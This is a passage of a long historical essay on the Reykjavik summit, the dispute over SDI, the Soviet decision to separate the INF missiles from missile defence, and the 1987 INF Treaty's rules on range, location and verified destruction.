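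American analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet defences. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War* quotes a 1983 US intelligence estimate that Moscow would probably doubt its defences could handle a large attack by intact American forces, but would value them for blunting a weakened American retaliation.

Reagan replied that neither side could deploy defences for ten years, and that by then there would be no missiles left to shoot down. This answered part of the objection, but it relied on both countries finishing the cuts. It also did not address the last years of the timetable, when the United States might have a tested system ready to build and the Soviet Union might have few missiles left.

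Reagan's offer to share the technology was meant to remove that fear, but Gorbachev did not believe it, saying the United States would not even share milking machines. Savranskaya and Blanton think the offer was apparently sincere and wonder what would have happened if Gorbachev had accepted it, since Washington would then have had to deliver or explain why not. They also expect the American military and foreign policy establishment would have fiercely fought sharing the technology. Even if Reagan was sincere, Gorbachev had good reason for doubt, because Reagan had little more than two years left in office and sharing a shield would show the other side how to get through it.

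Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet specialist on the United States, made the most precise objection during the experts' overnight session. He told Nitze that the American terms required "an exceptional level of trust" and that Moscow could not accept them. Under those terms, the Soviet Union would dismantle its missiles first and find out later whether Washington had kept to the treaty as Moscow understood it. If the Soviet Union broke off halfway, it could not quickly replace the missiles it had scrapped, while the United States would keep everything it had learned from its missile defence tests.

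### Why Gorbachev held firm

The simplest explanation is that Gorbachev believed SDI might work and was frightened of it. Shultz told Yonas in 2014 that Gorbachev had been convinced the Americans already had a successful technology. Reagan had encouraged such beliefs by exaggerating the programme's progress.

The papers that Soviet officials wrote before the summit are less alarming than this. *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*, by Holloway, includes four of them in translation. According to the longest, the Soviet Union was four to five years behind in research on space-based defences and roughly level on ground-based ones. The officials counted ten American underground nuclear tests and five Soviet ones towards an X-ray laser, a weapon that would use a nuclear explosion to power its beam. But they did not expect full deployment in space until after 2010, and they warned that their information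 about some American weapons might be exaggerated.

Gorbachev had also heard that SDI could be beaten cheaply. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. According to an essay in Boston Review, Soviet designers had drawn up 200 possible countermeasures and narrowed them to 30, which would cost about a tenth as much as SDI was expected to. In March 1986 Gorbachev suggested to the Politburo that perhaps they should "just stop being afraid of the SDI", because the American arms industry was counting on Soviet fear to exhaust the Soviet Union.

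Seven months before Reykjavik, Gorbachev had the argument that would eventually let him set the dispute aside, but he may not have trusted it. The same essay suggests that Velikhov's commission hedged, that some weapon designers called SDI a bluff while asking for money to match it, and that Gorbachev lacked the technical knowledge to judge between them. Holloway finds little technical criticism of SDI in the briefing papers. He notes that Kataev, the defence industry official whose archive contained them, later regretted that Soviet specialists had paid too little attention to American scientists' critiques.

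Podvig, who has studied Kataev's archive, thinks Gorbachev's main problem was the Soviet defence industry. Its designers had welcomed Reagan's 1983 speech. One recalled his colleagues' reaction as "Now we are in business!" In July 1985, four months after Gorbachev took office, the government approved two large programmes that the industry presented as the answer to SDI, one for ground-based defences and one for weapons in space. Many of the projects were already years old. Podvig argues that Gorbachev was too new to block them, and that he needed American limits on SDI as an argument to take to the heads of the industry.

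This explanation fits especially well with the fact that in October 1986 the Soviet Union was itself close to launching a test craft for a space weapon. The spacecraft, Skif-DM, was a mock-up of an orbiting laser station. Engineers had largely finished it by then and planned to have it release targets in orbit, then track them with radar and a low-power laser. Gorbachev's own draft at Reykjavik would have banned such experiments.

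Gorbachev's later conduct also partly supports Podvig. In February 1987 the Soviet authorities cancelled the target experiments and another that would have simulated a laser weapon. According to Yonas, Gorbachev flew to the launch site in May, announced that there would be no launch, and then changed his mind after an evening with the industry's leaders. The rocket flew on 15 May, but a software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit, and by September work on its successor had stopped. These cuts came without any American promise on SDI, so Gorbachev cannot have needed one as badly as Podvig's argument implies. Podvig's answer is that Reykjavik had shown Washington to be open to disarmament, which made it easier to move money and attention away from the weapons programmes. He offers the argument as his own view and cites no document in which Gorbachev gives this reason.

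The two explanations overlap more than they seem to. Before leaving for Iceland, Gorbachev told the Politburo that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race because it was already at the limit of its capabilities. He seems to have feared the cost of competing with SDI, and the pressure to compete came from people in Moscow.

Gorbachev's instructions probably mattered too. Holloway points out that the Politburo had approved them in a resolution, so Gorbachev probably could not go beyond them. The resolution included the laboratory limit, and he had cleared the missile concessions in advance. That would explain why he could give up so much on missiles in two days and nothing on laboratories.

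### The softer position of 30 October

The Politburo returned to the subject on 30 October, eighteen days after the summit. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, Gorbachev and Shevardnadze discussed when to reveal a new position that would allow tests in the atmosphere and at land ranges but still rule them out in space. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, considered this a serious concession.

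They conclude from the minutes that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's formula. That goes too far, because Reagan's text left the United States free to test in space if it adopted the broad reading, and Gorbachev still ruled out such tests. But he had dropped the demand that broke up the talks at Reykjavik, where he had told Reagan that letting the work out into the atmosphere was as unacceptable as letting it into space.

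The change shows that the laboratory limit was negotiable, although Gorbachev had defended it as a matter of principle. It also fits Holloway's view of Gorbachev's instructions, because he changed the position in the Politburo, which had set it. It does not settle whether he feared SDI or his own defence industry, since a ban on tests in space would have held back both American and Soviet lasers.

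A hint of the new position came in the last minutes of the summit. In the Soviet transcript, Gorbachev says he will sign in two minutes if Reagan agrees to ban tests in space, and does not mention laboratories. In the American record, he makes the same offer and then rereads his draft, which does mention laboratories. He was probably using shorthand, but Reagan did not ask whether he meant to leave laboratories out.

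After the summit, the CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* reported that Soviet comments seemed to imply some flexibility about which tests the treaty allowed, and that Gorbachev and Karpov were denying they had ever asked the United States to give up SDI. But when Shevardnadze raised new proposals on the treaty with Shultz in Vienna in early November, Shultz refused to discuss them. The Iran-Contra scandal, over secret American arms sales to Iran, broke that month, and Reagan lost much of his popularity and his national security adviser, John Poindexter, because of it. Nobody can know whether Reagan would have accepted the softer terms on 12 October. They would have allowed outdoor research, as he had asked, and his critics could not have quoted the word "laboratory" against him.

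### How the dispute lost its force

On 14 October, two days after the summit, the Politburo asked the military and the defence industry to speed up work on ways to defeat an American shield. They presented the results in July 1987. Missiles would burn their engines more briefly, leaving less time to hit them during launch, and would spin so that a laser could not heat one spot for long. They would also release decoys and manoeuvrable warheads. Engineers studied giving one heavy missile eight second stages, so that a defence would face many targets early in the flight. A parallel programme aimed to attack the shield's satellites.

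According to Podvig, most of these projects used proven technology and were relatively inexpensive, and the plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to continue arms reductions. The Soviet Union designed the missile measures for use if strategic arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty, and it never put them into effect because neither happened. A few anti-SDI projects reached flight tests by 1990, including two anti-satellite systems.

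Gorbachev's tone on SDI was quite different when he came to Washington in December 1987 to sign the INF Treaty. *Reagan, Gorbachev and Reykjavik (II)* (Krepon, 2014) repeats an account by the journalist Strobe Talbott in which Gorbachev tells Reagan to go ahead and deploy SDI if he ends up with a system he wants. "I think you're wasting money," Gorbachev added, and said the Soviet Union could respond more cheaply and effectively.

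The American programme was shrinking as well. Democrats in Congress had been limiting its funding and scope since before Reykjavik. Krepon argues that the summit hurt it further, because advanced space-based defences were hard to justify once both governments had agreed in principle to deep cuts in the missiles those defences were meant to stop. Under President George H. W. Bush, the emphasis moved to land- and sea-based interceptors. According to Podvig (2013), SDI had encouraged the Soviet Union to build better missiles instead of giving them up.

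Some historians still credit SDI with pushing the Soviet system towards collapse. Yonas does not accept this theory, though it would reflect well on him. He says the programme had few if any technical accomplishments in 1986, and compares the idea to knocking over a sumo wrestler with a feather.

### Trading a weapon that does not exist

Reagan and Gorbachev found missiles much easier to trade than limits on SDI. Gorbachev could list both countries' launchers on a sheet of paper, and each man could judge what 100 warheads in Asia were worth to him. SDI was a research programme, and to judge the value of ten years of testing they would have had to know whether the weapons would work, how soon, against how many missiles, and how much it would cost to defeat them. Soviet expectations differed widely even on timing. Velikhov recalled that his country's negotiators and military experts thought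 the Americans would deploy weapons in space by 1990, two decades earlier than the date in the briefing paper.

This uncertainty made SDI matter more to both men. Reagan would not easily give up something that might one day protect the whole country, even though he admitted that it might never be built. Gorbachev had to consider what a working shield would do to the Soviet Union, even though his scientists doubted there would be one. Each man bargained as though SDI would succeed. Governments trying to limit AI systems that nobody has yet built could face the same difficulty.

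There were no weapons to count, so the two sides had to limit an activity, and they ended up arguing over the meaning of "laboratory". A ban confined to tests in space would have been easier to define and to check. Each country could track objects in orbit with its own sensors, but neither could have seen as easily whether an experiment inside a closed building on the other's territory broke the ban. The position of 30 October was better than the Reykjavik draft in this respect.

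In hindsight, the laboratory limit would have constrained the United States very little, since it had no large-scale missile defence to deploy in 1996. Opponents of the limit were more immediately worried that Congress would not fund a programme confined to research. Yonas thinks they were mistaken, because Congress had tended to give the laboratories more money after earlier limits on nuclear testing. Progress in laser physics would not have settled this disagreement, which was about American politics. Gorbachev's difficulty, however, did depend partly on engineering. By the summer of 1987 his designers had given him a list of countermeasures that the Soviet Union could afford, and stopping SDI was no longer worth giving up an agreement on missiles.

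## How the missile question was separated from missile defence

Gorbachev took the INF missiles out of the package on 28 February 1987, about five months before his designers presented their results. His advisers argued for this mainly because the administration in Washington had spent the winter backing away from much of what Reagan had discussed at Reykjavik. Their argument had little to do with lasers.

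### The American retreat

Reagan signed his instructions for following up the summit on 3 November 1986. According to the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 250*, he stood by his last offer to Gorbachev. He asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how the United States could safely give up all its ballistic missiles by 1996, leaving only bombers and cruise missiles in its strategic forces. Their plan had to keep the overall risk roughly constant and stay within existing budget plans. He wanted no change in current weapons programmes until Moscow agreed, because he expected the Soviets to accept any cut and give nothing in return. He also repeated his objection to the package.

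The Chiefs gave Reagan a first answer on 19 December. Admiral William Crowe, their chairman, said that the zero option for Europe "has great promise" and that halving strategic forces would not endanger the American deterrent. But the Chiefs had reservations about eliminating ballistic missiles. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting*, General John Wickham, the army's chief of staff, estimated that modernising the ground forces in time for this would cost $180 billion. Reagan assured them that he was not "living in a dream world".

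By then Reagan was in a weak position to press the point. Early that month he noted in his diary that 71 per cent of Americans liked him but 60 per cent did not think he was telling the truth about the arms sales to Iran. Frank Carlucci replaced Poindexter as national security adviser and, according to the National Security Archive, had no interest in Reagan's hopes of abolishing nuclear weapons.

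In their full report of more than a hundred pages, the Chiefs put the extra cost of a world without ballistic missiles at about $390 billion, split fairly evenly among nuclear forces, defences against Soviet bombers and missiles, and conventional forces. They could hold down the risk or the cost, but not both, and they advised Reagan to defer the goal. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger called the cost "enormous and really quite unachievable". Carlucci, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, recommended doing no more work on the idea unless Moscow showed interest, and Reagan approved. The Reagan Library's *NSDD 250*, a list of the papers in one White House file, includes a staff memo of 31 March 1987 to Carlucci about the report, so the matter was probably closed that spring.

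Everyone in this exchange treated the INF terms as the easy part. The Chiefs objected to the second half of Reagan's ten-year timetable, but they had told him in December that they could accept the zero option in Europe.

The administration hardened its position on missile defence at the same time. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* records an ill-tempered discussion in February 1987 among Reagan's senior advisers about what to offer Moscow. Weinberger's department wanted to promise not to deploy defences until 1991, five years less than Reagan had offered at Reykjavik. Kenneth Adelman, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said this "walks us back from Reykjavik". Weinberger saw no problem, since the Soviets had turned the offer down and the United States could withdraw it.

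Shultz's department had drafted an alternative that might have avoided the dispute over the word "laboratory". The two countries would agree on physical thresholds, such as a laser's power, the size of its optics or an interceptor's speed. Each could test freely below the thresholds, and agreed limits would apply above them. Adelman called this a swamp and said nobody could verify it. Shultz refused to discuss it in a meeting whose contents he expected to leak. Reagan, meanwhile, proposed building an international shield against any country's missiles, and answered "Hell no!" when Weinberger asked whether the United States would wait for Soviet consent.

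Moscow was therefore unlikely to win early limits on SDI, and it could not get an INF treaty as long as it kept the package together. In another directive early in 1987, Reagan called the package "a major step backward" and said its purpose was to kill SDI (the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*).

### Moscow unties the package

In the first week of February a group from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy association, visited Moscow. It included the former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and Cyrus Vance, the former defence secretary Harold Brown, and Jeane Kirkpatrick, Reagan's former ambassador to the United Nations. According to the National Security Archive's guide to that year's Soviet and American records (2019), Marshal Akhromeyev complained to the group that Washington had backtracked since the summit. He doubted that the Geneva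 talks would get anywhere in Reagan's last two years, but still insisted on the package. His visitors told him that Congress would never have ratified what Reagan had discussed at Reykjavik, and that the two sides could make progress only by taking the subjects separately.

Early in 1987 Gorbachev held an international forum on nuclear disarmament and allowed the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom he had recently released from internal exile, to speak. Sakharov gave similar advice, calling for quick arms control agreements even if that meant negotiating on INF missiles alone. The writer Frances FitzGerald gives his speech much of the credit for breaking the deadlock. Savranskaya and Blanton think the internal papers point to other people, above all Alexander Yakovlev, a close ally of Gorbachev's in the party leadership.

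Yakovlev sent Gorbachev a long memo on 25 February about what the American visitors had said. He argued that the right wing dominated the administration and that Iran-Contra had weakened Reagan. In his view, if Gorbachev wanted any arms agreement before Reagan left office, he had to soon offer something large enough to make Washington negotiate. Yakovlev's more immediate reason was that the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear testing after a long pause. This would hurt Gorbachev's reputation in Europe, and untying the package would offset the damage. Yakovlev told him that the concessions would not affect Soviet security.

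The Politburo met the next day, the same day the Soviet Union carried out the nuclear test. Gromyko formally proposed untying the package, though the National Security Archive thinks the leaders had probably settled the matter beforehand. Gorbachev argued that nothing else would restart the talks. He wanted to invite Shultz to Moscow, finish an INF agreement quickly and then turn to strategic arms. Shevardnadze repeated Yakovlev's point about European opinion. Everyone who spoke supported the proposal, including the defence minister, Marshal Sergei Sokolov, who would soon attack the results. His ministry had accepted the INF terms at Reykjavik only as part of a deal that also covered strategic arms and SDI, so the decision removed the condition on which the military had agreed.

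Gorbachev announced on 28 February that the Soviet Union would seek a separate INF agreement. Yuli Vorontsov, the chief Soviet negotiator, handed the text to Kampelman in Geneva that evening and then called on Nitze. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, the Soviet leadership wanted the agreement "without delay", based explicitly on the terms reached at the Reykjavik summit. The Soviets called this "a fully prepared accord". The Americans had repeatedly said that a separate INF agreement would pose no problem, and the Soviets reminded them of this and invited them to prove it.

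Gorbachev had released only the part of the package on which the two sides were closest. The same text made any strategic arms treaty conditional on keeping weapons out of space, so he was still holding back the cuts Washington wanted most, hoping to restrain SDI.

### What Shultz took home from Moscow

The American delegation presented a draft treaty on 4 March. The main difficulty, as Nitze and Vorontsov had already found, was missiles with ranges below 1,000 kilometres. The Soviet Union had many of them and the United States had none, so the Reykjavik freeze would have left the Soviet Union with a monopoly. Washington therefore wanted the right to build up to the Soviet number, which it could do, for example, by removing a rocket stage from the Pershing II to shorten its range.

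Vorontsov asked Nitze how this would look to the public, with the Pershing IIs officially gone and nothing really changed. He also asked how anyone could tell the two versions apart, and said the Americans could modify the shorter version to fly farther again. Nitze said the simplest way to avoid these problems would be to give up all the INF missiles, including the 100 warheads on each side. Vorontsov said that would please the Chinese. Nitze asked whether that would be so bad, and Vorontsov said maybe not. Five months later, the two sides agreed to give up all the INF missiles.

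Shultz went to Moscow in April although the Senate had urged him to stay at home because of a spy scandal at the American embassy. The case later collapsed because investigators had coerced the Marine guards into false confessions. Gorbachev received him on 14 April and argued about the right to match. He said the Soviet Union was willing to destroy every missile of this class, and asked why the United States needed permission to build some. He also agreed for the first time to eliminate both intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles everywhere, which diplomats came to call the "global double zero". Shultz had no instructions to accept and did not take up the offer. Gorbachev complained that the Americans kept squeezing him for concessions and were not treating the Soviet Union as a great power.

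Shultz had also obtained the concession that would cause Gorbachev the most trouble at home, the inclusion of the SS-23. The Soviets called this new and highly mobile missile the Oka. Soviet engineers had tested it to 400 kilometres, below the proposed treaty's 500-kilometre floor. Shultz insisted on including it and warned that the United States would otherwise have to deploy a similar missile in Europe. Shevardnadze agreed in principle on 13 April, and Gorbachev confirmed it the next day. The Soviet Union would have to destroy 239 of the missiles.

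The army's leaders had opposed this, and Gorbachev arranged to avoid hearing their objections. Akhromeyev normally attended every discussion of INF missiles, but on 14 April he was invited only to the later part of the meeting, on strategic arms. The next day's newspapers gave the impression that he had been present throughout, and Shevardnadze wrote in his memoirs that the marshal had sat beside Gorbachev during the negotiations on INF missiles. Savranskaya and Blanton checked the transcripts and found that Akhromeyev had been absent from that entire part of the meeting.

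Sokolov called the decision a "state crime". At the end of May a West German amateur pilot, Mathias Rust, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed in the centre of Moscow. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to dismiss Sokolov and other senior officers who opposed the treaty, and replaced Sokolov with the more compliant Dmitry Yazov. Officers who kept objecting at party meetings faced threats of disciplinary action. According to Akhromeyev, the military leadership gave way only about a week before the signing.

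Papers from Kataev's archive show that in October 1987 the Soviet arms control committee considered whether to tell Washington the SS-23's real capability. Its briefing note gave a range of up to 600 kilometres for a modified version, and advised the leadership to keep declaring 400. Russian memoirs often present the SS-23 as a gift to the Americans, a 400-kilometre missile that Gorbachev gave up under a 500-kilometre rule. Shultz's demand had a better technical basis than Gorbachev's critics allowed, although he had not seen these papers when he was bargaining.

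In the same month as the Moscow talks, Gorbachev told the Politburo that the conversation had been "good but empty", without mentioning the SS-23.

### Persuading Bonn

Gorbachev had now offered more than NATO had asked for, and the allies had to decide whether to accept. Shultz flew from Moscow to brief them and said that if they refused to eliminate the shorter-range missiles, they would have to deploy their own. Most of those would go to West Germany.

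West Germany's government had lobbied for the zero option in 1981, but in 1987 it split over the double version. Geiger, in the volume edited by Gassert and colleagues, reconstructs the dispute from German records. Foreign Minister Hans-Dietrich Genscher wanted both classes of missile gone. He pointed out that the Soviets would have to destroy far more than NATO, and that the West had been asking for this for years. Defence Minister Manfred Wörner warned Chancellor Helmut Kohl that NATO would lose the ground-launched missiles that could reach Soviet territory. Members of Kohl's party had a slogan, "the shorter the range, the deader the Germans", because the ground-launched nuclear weapons left in Europe would have ranges below 500 kilometres and would explode in West or East Germany.

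Kohl wanted a low, equal ceiling on the shorter-range missiles. He complained to the Belgian prime minister that Washington was now repeating the peace movement's old argument that America's strategic forces were enough of a deterrent. In the spring, Genscher was enthusiastic about the double zero, while Kohl was looking for a compromise. The National Security Archive describes Kohl as the NATO leader most in favour of the double zero and Thatcher as the most doubtful, but the German records do not support that description of Kohl for the spring.

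Most West German voters wanted the missiles gone, and the alternative, converting Pershing IIs, was even more awkward for Bonn. The government had spent years assuring the public that the Pershing II could not reach Moscow. If engineers could easily shorten its range, people would reasonably ask whether they could also lengthen it. NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the double zero on 12 June, and Reagan made it American policy the next day. In July Gorbachev presented it to the Politburo as a new Soviet position, three months after he put it to Shultz. He admitted that the Soviet Union would destroy many more missiles than the United States, but said this was justified if it cleared Europe of nuclear weapons. Later that month he announced that he would also give up the 100 warheads in Asia.

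The remaining obstacle was West Germany's 72 older Pershing IA missiles, for which the United States held the nuclear warheads. Moscow wanted them eliminated too. Washington refused on principle to negotiate about an ally's weapons, and the Pentagon made matters worse by proposing to convert Pershing IIs to a shorter range and give them to the Germans. Kohl solved the problem on 26 August by promising to dismantle the Pershing IAs once the two superpowers had destroyed their own missiles. Reagan later said he had privately appealed to Kohl beforehand. The Soviets still suspected a trick, because the Americans would not commit in writing to destroying the warheads. Reagan's staff advised him to keep refusing to negotiate about allies' weapons, but to assure Moscow that nobody would use the warheads for anything else.

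The arrangement kept the Pershing IAs out of the treaty, as Washington insisted, but still eliminated them, as Moscow wanted. It depended on Kohl agreeing to give them up, which neither superpower could formally ask him to do.

### A last attempt to link the subjects

Reagan gave Moscow nothing on SDI in exchange. In May he had told his negotiators to offer a seven-year commitment to the ABM Treaty, down from the ten years he had accepted at Reykjavik. On 8 September his advisers debated whether to soften the US positions on strategic arms and SDI, and he sided with Weinberger against any change. But he overruled Weinberger on INF, refusing to let him keep some of the missiles armed with non-nuclear warheads. Shevardnadze came to Washington a week later and agreed in principle on an INF treaty and a summit.

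Gorbachev then tried once more to make progress on strategic arms, using the date of the Washington summit as leverage. When Shultz visited Moscow on 23 October, Gorbachev wanted the two of them to draft the main provisions of a strategic treaty in time for the summit. Shultz preferred to leave the work to the delegations in Geneva. Gorbachev called Shultz's position "foggy", and Shultz went home without a date. Five days later Gorbachev wrote to Reagan proposing the first ten days of December.

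Gorbachev may have thought that signing an INF treaty would help him more with strategic arms than delaying it would. He hoped to sign the strategic treaty when Reagan visited Moscow in 1988, but the two governments did not sign it until 1991.

### Did Reykjavik produce the treaty?

Comparing the terms of October 1986 with those of December 1987 is a good place to start.

| Subject | Reykjavik, October 1986 | The treaty, December 1987 |
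|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles in Europe | None | None |
| Intermediate-range warheads elsewhere | 100 each | None |
| Shorter-range missiles | A freeze, then talks | None |
| British and French forces | Outside the agreement | Outside the agreement |
| Missile defence | Part of the package | Separate |

Two of the table's five rows are the same. The best evidence for the summit's influence is the Soviet text of 28 February 1987, in which Moscow cited Reykjavik as the source of its terms and saw no need to renegotiate them. The Joint Chiefs' remarks in December 1986 are further evidence, since they show that those terms had support in Washington when most of the summit's other ideas were losing it.

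But the summit also delayed the treaty. Moscow had wavered in 1985 over whether to link the missiles to SDI, but at Reykjavik Gorbachev firmly linked them, and he took four and a half months to reverse himself. The remaining changes came from the bargaining of April to July, when the Americans asked for equality on shorter-range missiles and Gorbachev decided he would rather eliminate them.

Some people credit NATO's deployments with the change in Gorbachev's position. His memoirs partly support this view, since he wrote that the treaty removed the threat from the Pershing IIs. The Soviet military supported the treaty chiefly for the same reason. Without these missiles, Moscow would have had little to gain from giving up its SS-20s. The deployments explain the timing of Gorbachev's move less well. When the first Pershing IIs arrived in 1983, the Soviets walked out of the talks. The last of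 them reached West Germany in the autumn of 1986, which fits better, but Yakovlev's case for acting in February 1987 rested on Reagan's political troubles and Europe's reaction to a nuclear test.

Soviet politics and economics explain more of the timing. Gorbachev wanted to end an arms race that he thought was ruining the economy, and he had promised breakthroughs abroad that he had not delivered. The INF missiles were a small share of either arsenal, so scrapping them could not have saved much money, but it might lead to further cuts. At the Politburo session of 26 February, he spoke of the INF agreement as a step towards cuts in strategic arms. The record of that session and Yakovlev's memo are the strongest documentary evidence for this explanation.

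The same memo also supports the argument that Reagan's weakness helped produce the treaty, though not in its usual form. Granieri, in his chapter of the same volume, argues that by early 1987 a damaged president needed a success, and that Gorbachev provided one. Reagan's approval rating did rise from 50 to 58 per cent after the Washington summit. But if weakness had made him desperate, he should have conceded more, and he gave up nothing on SDI. He also angered many of his own supporters. *National Review*, the conservative magazine that had backed his rise, ran a cover in May 1987 about "Reagan's Suicide Pact". Yakovlev saw Reagan's weakness as a reason for the Soviet Union to move first, before the president ran out of time or authority to sign anything. Granieri thinks the treaty also depended on Reagan's long-standing wish to get rid of nuclear weapons, and that neither this nor the scandal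 would have been enough alone.

The evidence suggests that Reykjavik shaped the treaty's content more than its timing. Without the summit, the two sides might still have reached an INF agreement, along the lines of the interim limits Washington proposed after the Geneva summit. Those limits would have left hundreds of mobile missiles in service, and inspectors would have had to count them.

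## What the treaty banned and why the ban could be checked

Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty of seventeen articles, a memorandum of data, and two protocols, one on destroying the missiles and one on inspections. The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* reproduces all four. Reagan sent them to the Senate in January 1988 with an article-by-article analysis, the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), which explains the purpose of most of the rules. Many of the rules made it easier for each government to tell whether the other was complying, without themselves reducing either side's forces.

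### Which missiles counted

The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether their warheads were nuclear or conventional. It covered ballistic missiles, which coast along an arc for most of their flight, and cruise missiles, which fly on wings like small aircraft. Perle had told the Soviets at Reykjavik that an inspector could not tell a ship's nuclear cruise missile launchers from its conventional ones. The two governments avoided this problem on land by banning both nuclear and conventional missiles.

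They listed their existing missiles by name, with numbers as of 1 November 1987.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range (over 1,000 km) | Pershing II and ground-launched cruise missile: 689 | SS-20, SS-4 and SS-5: 826 |
| Shorter-range (500 to 1,000 km) | Pershing IA: 170 | SS-12 and SS-23: 926 |
| Tested but never deployed | Pershing IB: none left | SSC-X-4 cruise missile: 84 |
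| Total declared | 859 | 1,836 |
| Total destroyed by May 1991 | 846 | 1,846 |

The two governments corrected and updated the lists in 1988, so the last two rows differ slightly.

The treaty settled the argument over the SS-23 by listing the missiles by name. For any ballistic missile not on the list, it defined the range as the greatest distance to which the missile's owner had tested it. The Soviet Union said it had tested the SS-23 to only 400 kilometres, so that rule alone would not have banned it.

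The other side could observe the tested distance with radar and other sensors. But a country could lengthen a missile's range and never test it at full range. An opinion article of January 1988 asked what would stop the Soviet Union from doing this with its Scud B, a permitted 300-kilometre missile. Nothing would have stopped it, but Soviet commanders would then have had to rely on a missile that nobody had flown that far.

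The treaty defined a new cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel. The other side had to estimate this from what it knew about the missile, because a short test flight would not reveal it. The dispute that eventually ended the treaty was about a cruise missile.

Article VII contains what arms controllers call type rules. Once either side had tested or deployed one missile of a type as a weapon, every missile of that type counted as a weapon. Once one launcher had held or fired a banned missile, every launcher of that type counted as a launcher for it. As the White House explained, this meant the United States had to prove its case for only one missile. Without these rules, Moscow could have admitted that one launcher had fired an SS-20 and insisted that an identical launcher was for something else.

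The Soviet Union kept its SS-20s in sealed canisters about nineteen metres long, so a related rule counted each canister as a missile unless Moscow could show to Washington's satisfaction that it did not contain one. Soviet negotiators at first refused to supply a photograph of the SS-20 because, they said, the Americans would never see one outside its canister. They sent a picture on the morning of the signing. Michael Gordon tells this story in a newspaper report included in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), a file on the agency's resources for monitoring the treaty.

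The treaty also allowed some work that resembled what it banned. It exempted interceptor missiles and let each side keep up to 35 fixed launchers for research rockets, at listed sites, if it gave ten days' notice of every launch. The Americans needed the research launches to keep testing new warhead designs and missile defences, and the notice helped each side tell a research launch from a secret missile test.

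Senators then asked whether the ban would cover missiles carrying weapons not yet invented. The two governments answered in an exchange of notes in May 1988 that it applied to missiles carrying any device designed to damage or destroy a target, "based on either current or future technologies". The Reagan administration had relied on this kind of gap for its broad reading of the ABM Treaty.

### Lists, places and notices

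In the memorandum the Soviet Union listed 128 sites and the United States 30. Each entry for a missile base gave its coordinates and listed what was there. The Soviet base at Postavy in Belarus, for example, had nine SS-20s, nine launchers and nine garages, while Greenham Common had 101 cruise missiles and 29 launchers. The two sides also exchanged site plans, photographs, and the dimensions and weights of each missile. They had to update this information within 30 days of the treaty taking effect and every six months afterwards.

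Each government vouched only for its own figures, and signing the treaty did not mean accepting the other's. The lists therefore had to be checked, and the rules on location made that easier. An intermediate-range missile had to be in a listed deployment area, at a listed support site such as a depot or repair shop, or in transit between them, and having one anywhere else was a violation. After the first 30 days neither side could keep a missile at a missile factory, a launcher factory or a test range, and neither could ever keep one at a training centre. Dummy missiles for training had to follow the same location rules, because they could not always be distinguished from real ones in satellite images.

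A journey could take no more than 25 days. Within 48 hours of its end, the missile's owner had to report the route, the times, the means of transport and the missile's location at intervals of no more than four days. If a satellite photographed an SS-20 on a railway wagon, analysts could later check the photograph against the report. Because the report came afterwards, it did not reveal where the missile was while it was moving. The two governments sent these reports through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, communications offices that they had agreed in September 1987 to set up.

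The treaty also strengthened the old promise not to hide things from satellites. According to the White House, earlier agreements had prohibited only deliberate concealment, while the INF Treaty prohibited any concealment that interfered with verification, except for normal training and maintenance inside deployment areas.

### Destroying the missiles

The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988. Each side had to destroy its shorter-range missiles first, within eighteen months. Within 90 days, it had to move the deployed ones to a destruction site and their launchers to another site at least 1,000 kilometres away. The Soviet Union chose Saryozek in Kazakhstan for the missiles and Stankovo in Belarus for the launchers. American officials called this arrangement a "corral", and it took the weapons out of service long before they were destroyed. Each side had three years to destroy its intermediate-range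 missiles, and after 29 months could keep only enough to carry 200 warheads.

The protocol on elimination specifies in detail how the weapons and bases had to be destroyed. Workers had to burn or blow up the stages of a Pershing II and crush whatever was left. They had to slice cruise missiles in two lengthwise and cut off the wings and tail. They had to cut the lifting gear of launchers away from the assembly joints, where a mechanic could have reassembled the pieces. The Soviet Union could keep the truck under an SS-20 launcher, but only after removing the missile equipment and sawing at least 78 centimetres off the frame behind the rear axle. At the bases, crews had to demolish the missile shelters, break up the foundations and leave the remains in view of satellites for six months, or until inspectors had come.

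Each side could also destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them in the first six months. To keep these launches from serving as tests, the protocol barred both sides from using the missiles as targets for interceptors and from collecting flight data, except for unencrypted signals needed for safety. For the same reason, inspectors checked rocket stages for measuring instruments before workers burned them.

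American inspectors watched the Soviet Union destroy its first SS-12 at Saryozek in August 1988, and Soviet inspectors watched the United States destroy its first Pershing IA in Texas on 8 September. According to the Federation of American Scientists, both sides finished destroying their shorter-range missiles a month before the 30 November 1989 deadline. By the middle of May 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet Union scrapped its last launchers and transport vehicles at Sarny, in Ukraine, on 28 May, a few days before the three-year deadline.

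### Why zero was easier to check than a hundred

Under the terms Reagan and Gorbachev reached at Reykjavik, each side would have kept 100 warheads. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms-Control Obstacles That Needn't Be*, the Soviet Union could have kept 33 SS-20s with three warheads each, and the United States 100 missiles with one warhead each.

If an American satellite had then photographed five SS-20s on a road in Siberia, the picture would not have proved a breach, because the limit was 33. A photograph of six the next day might have included some of the same missiles. To prove a breach, analysts would have needed to find 34 at about the same time, or to recognise individual missiles.

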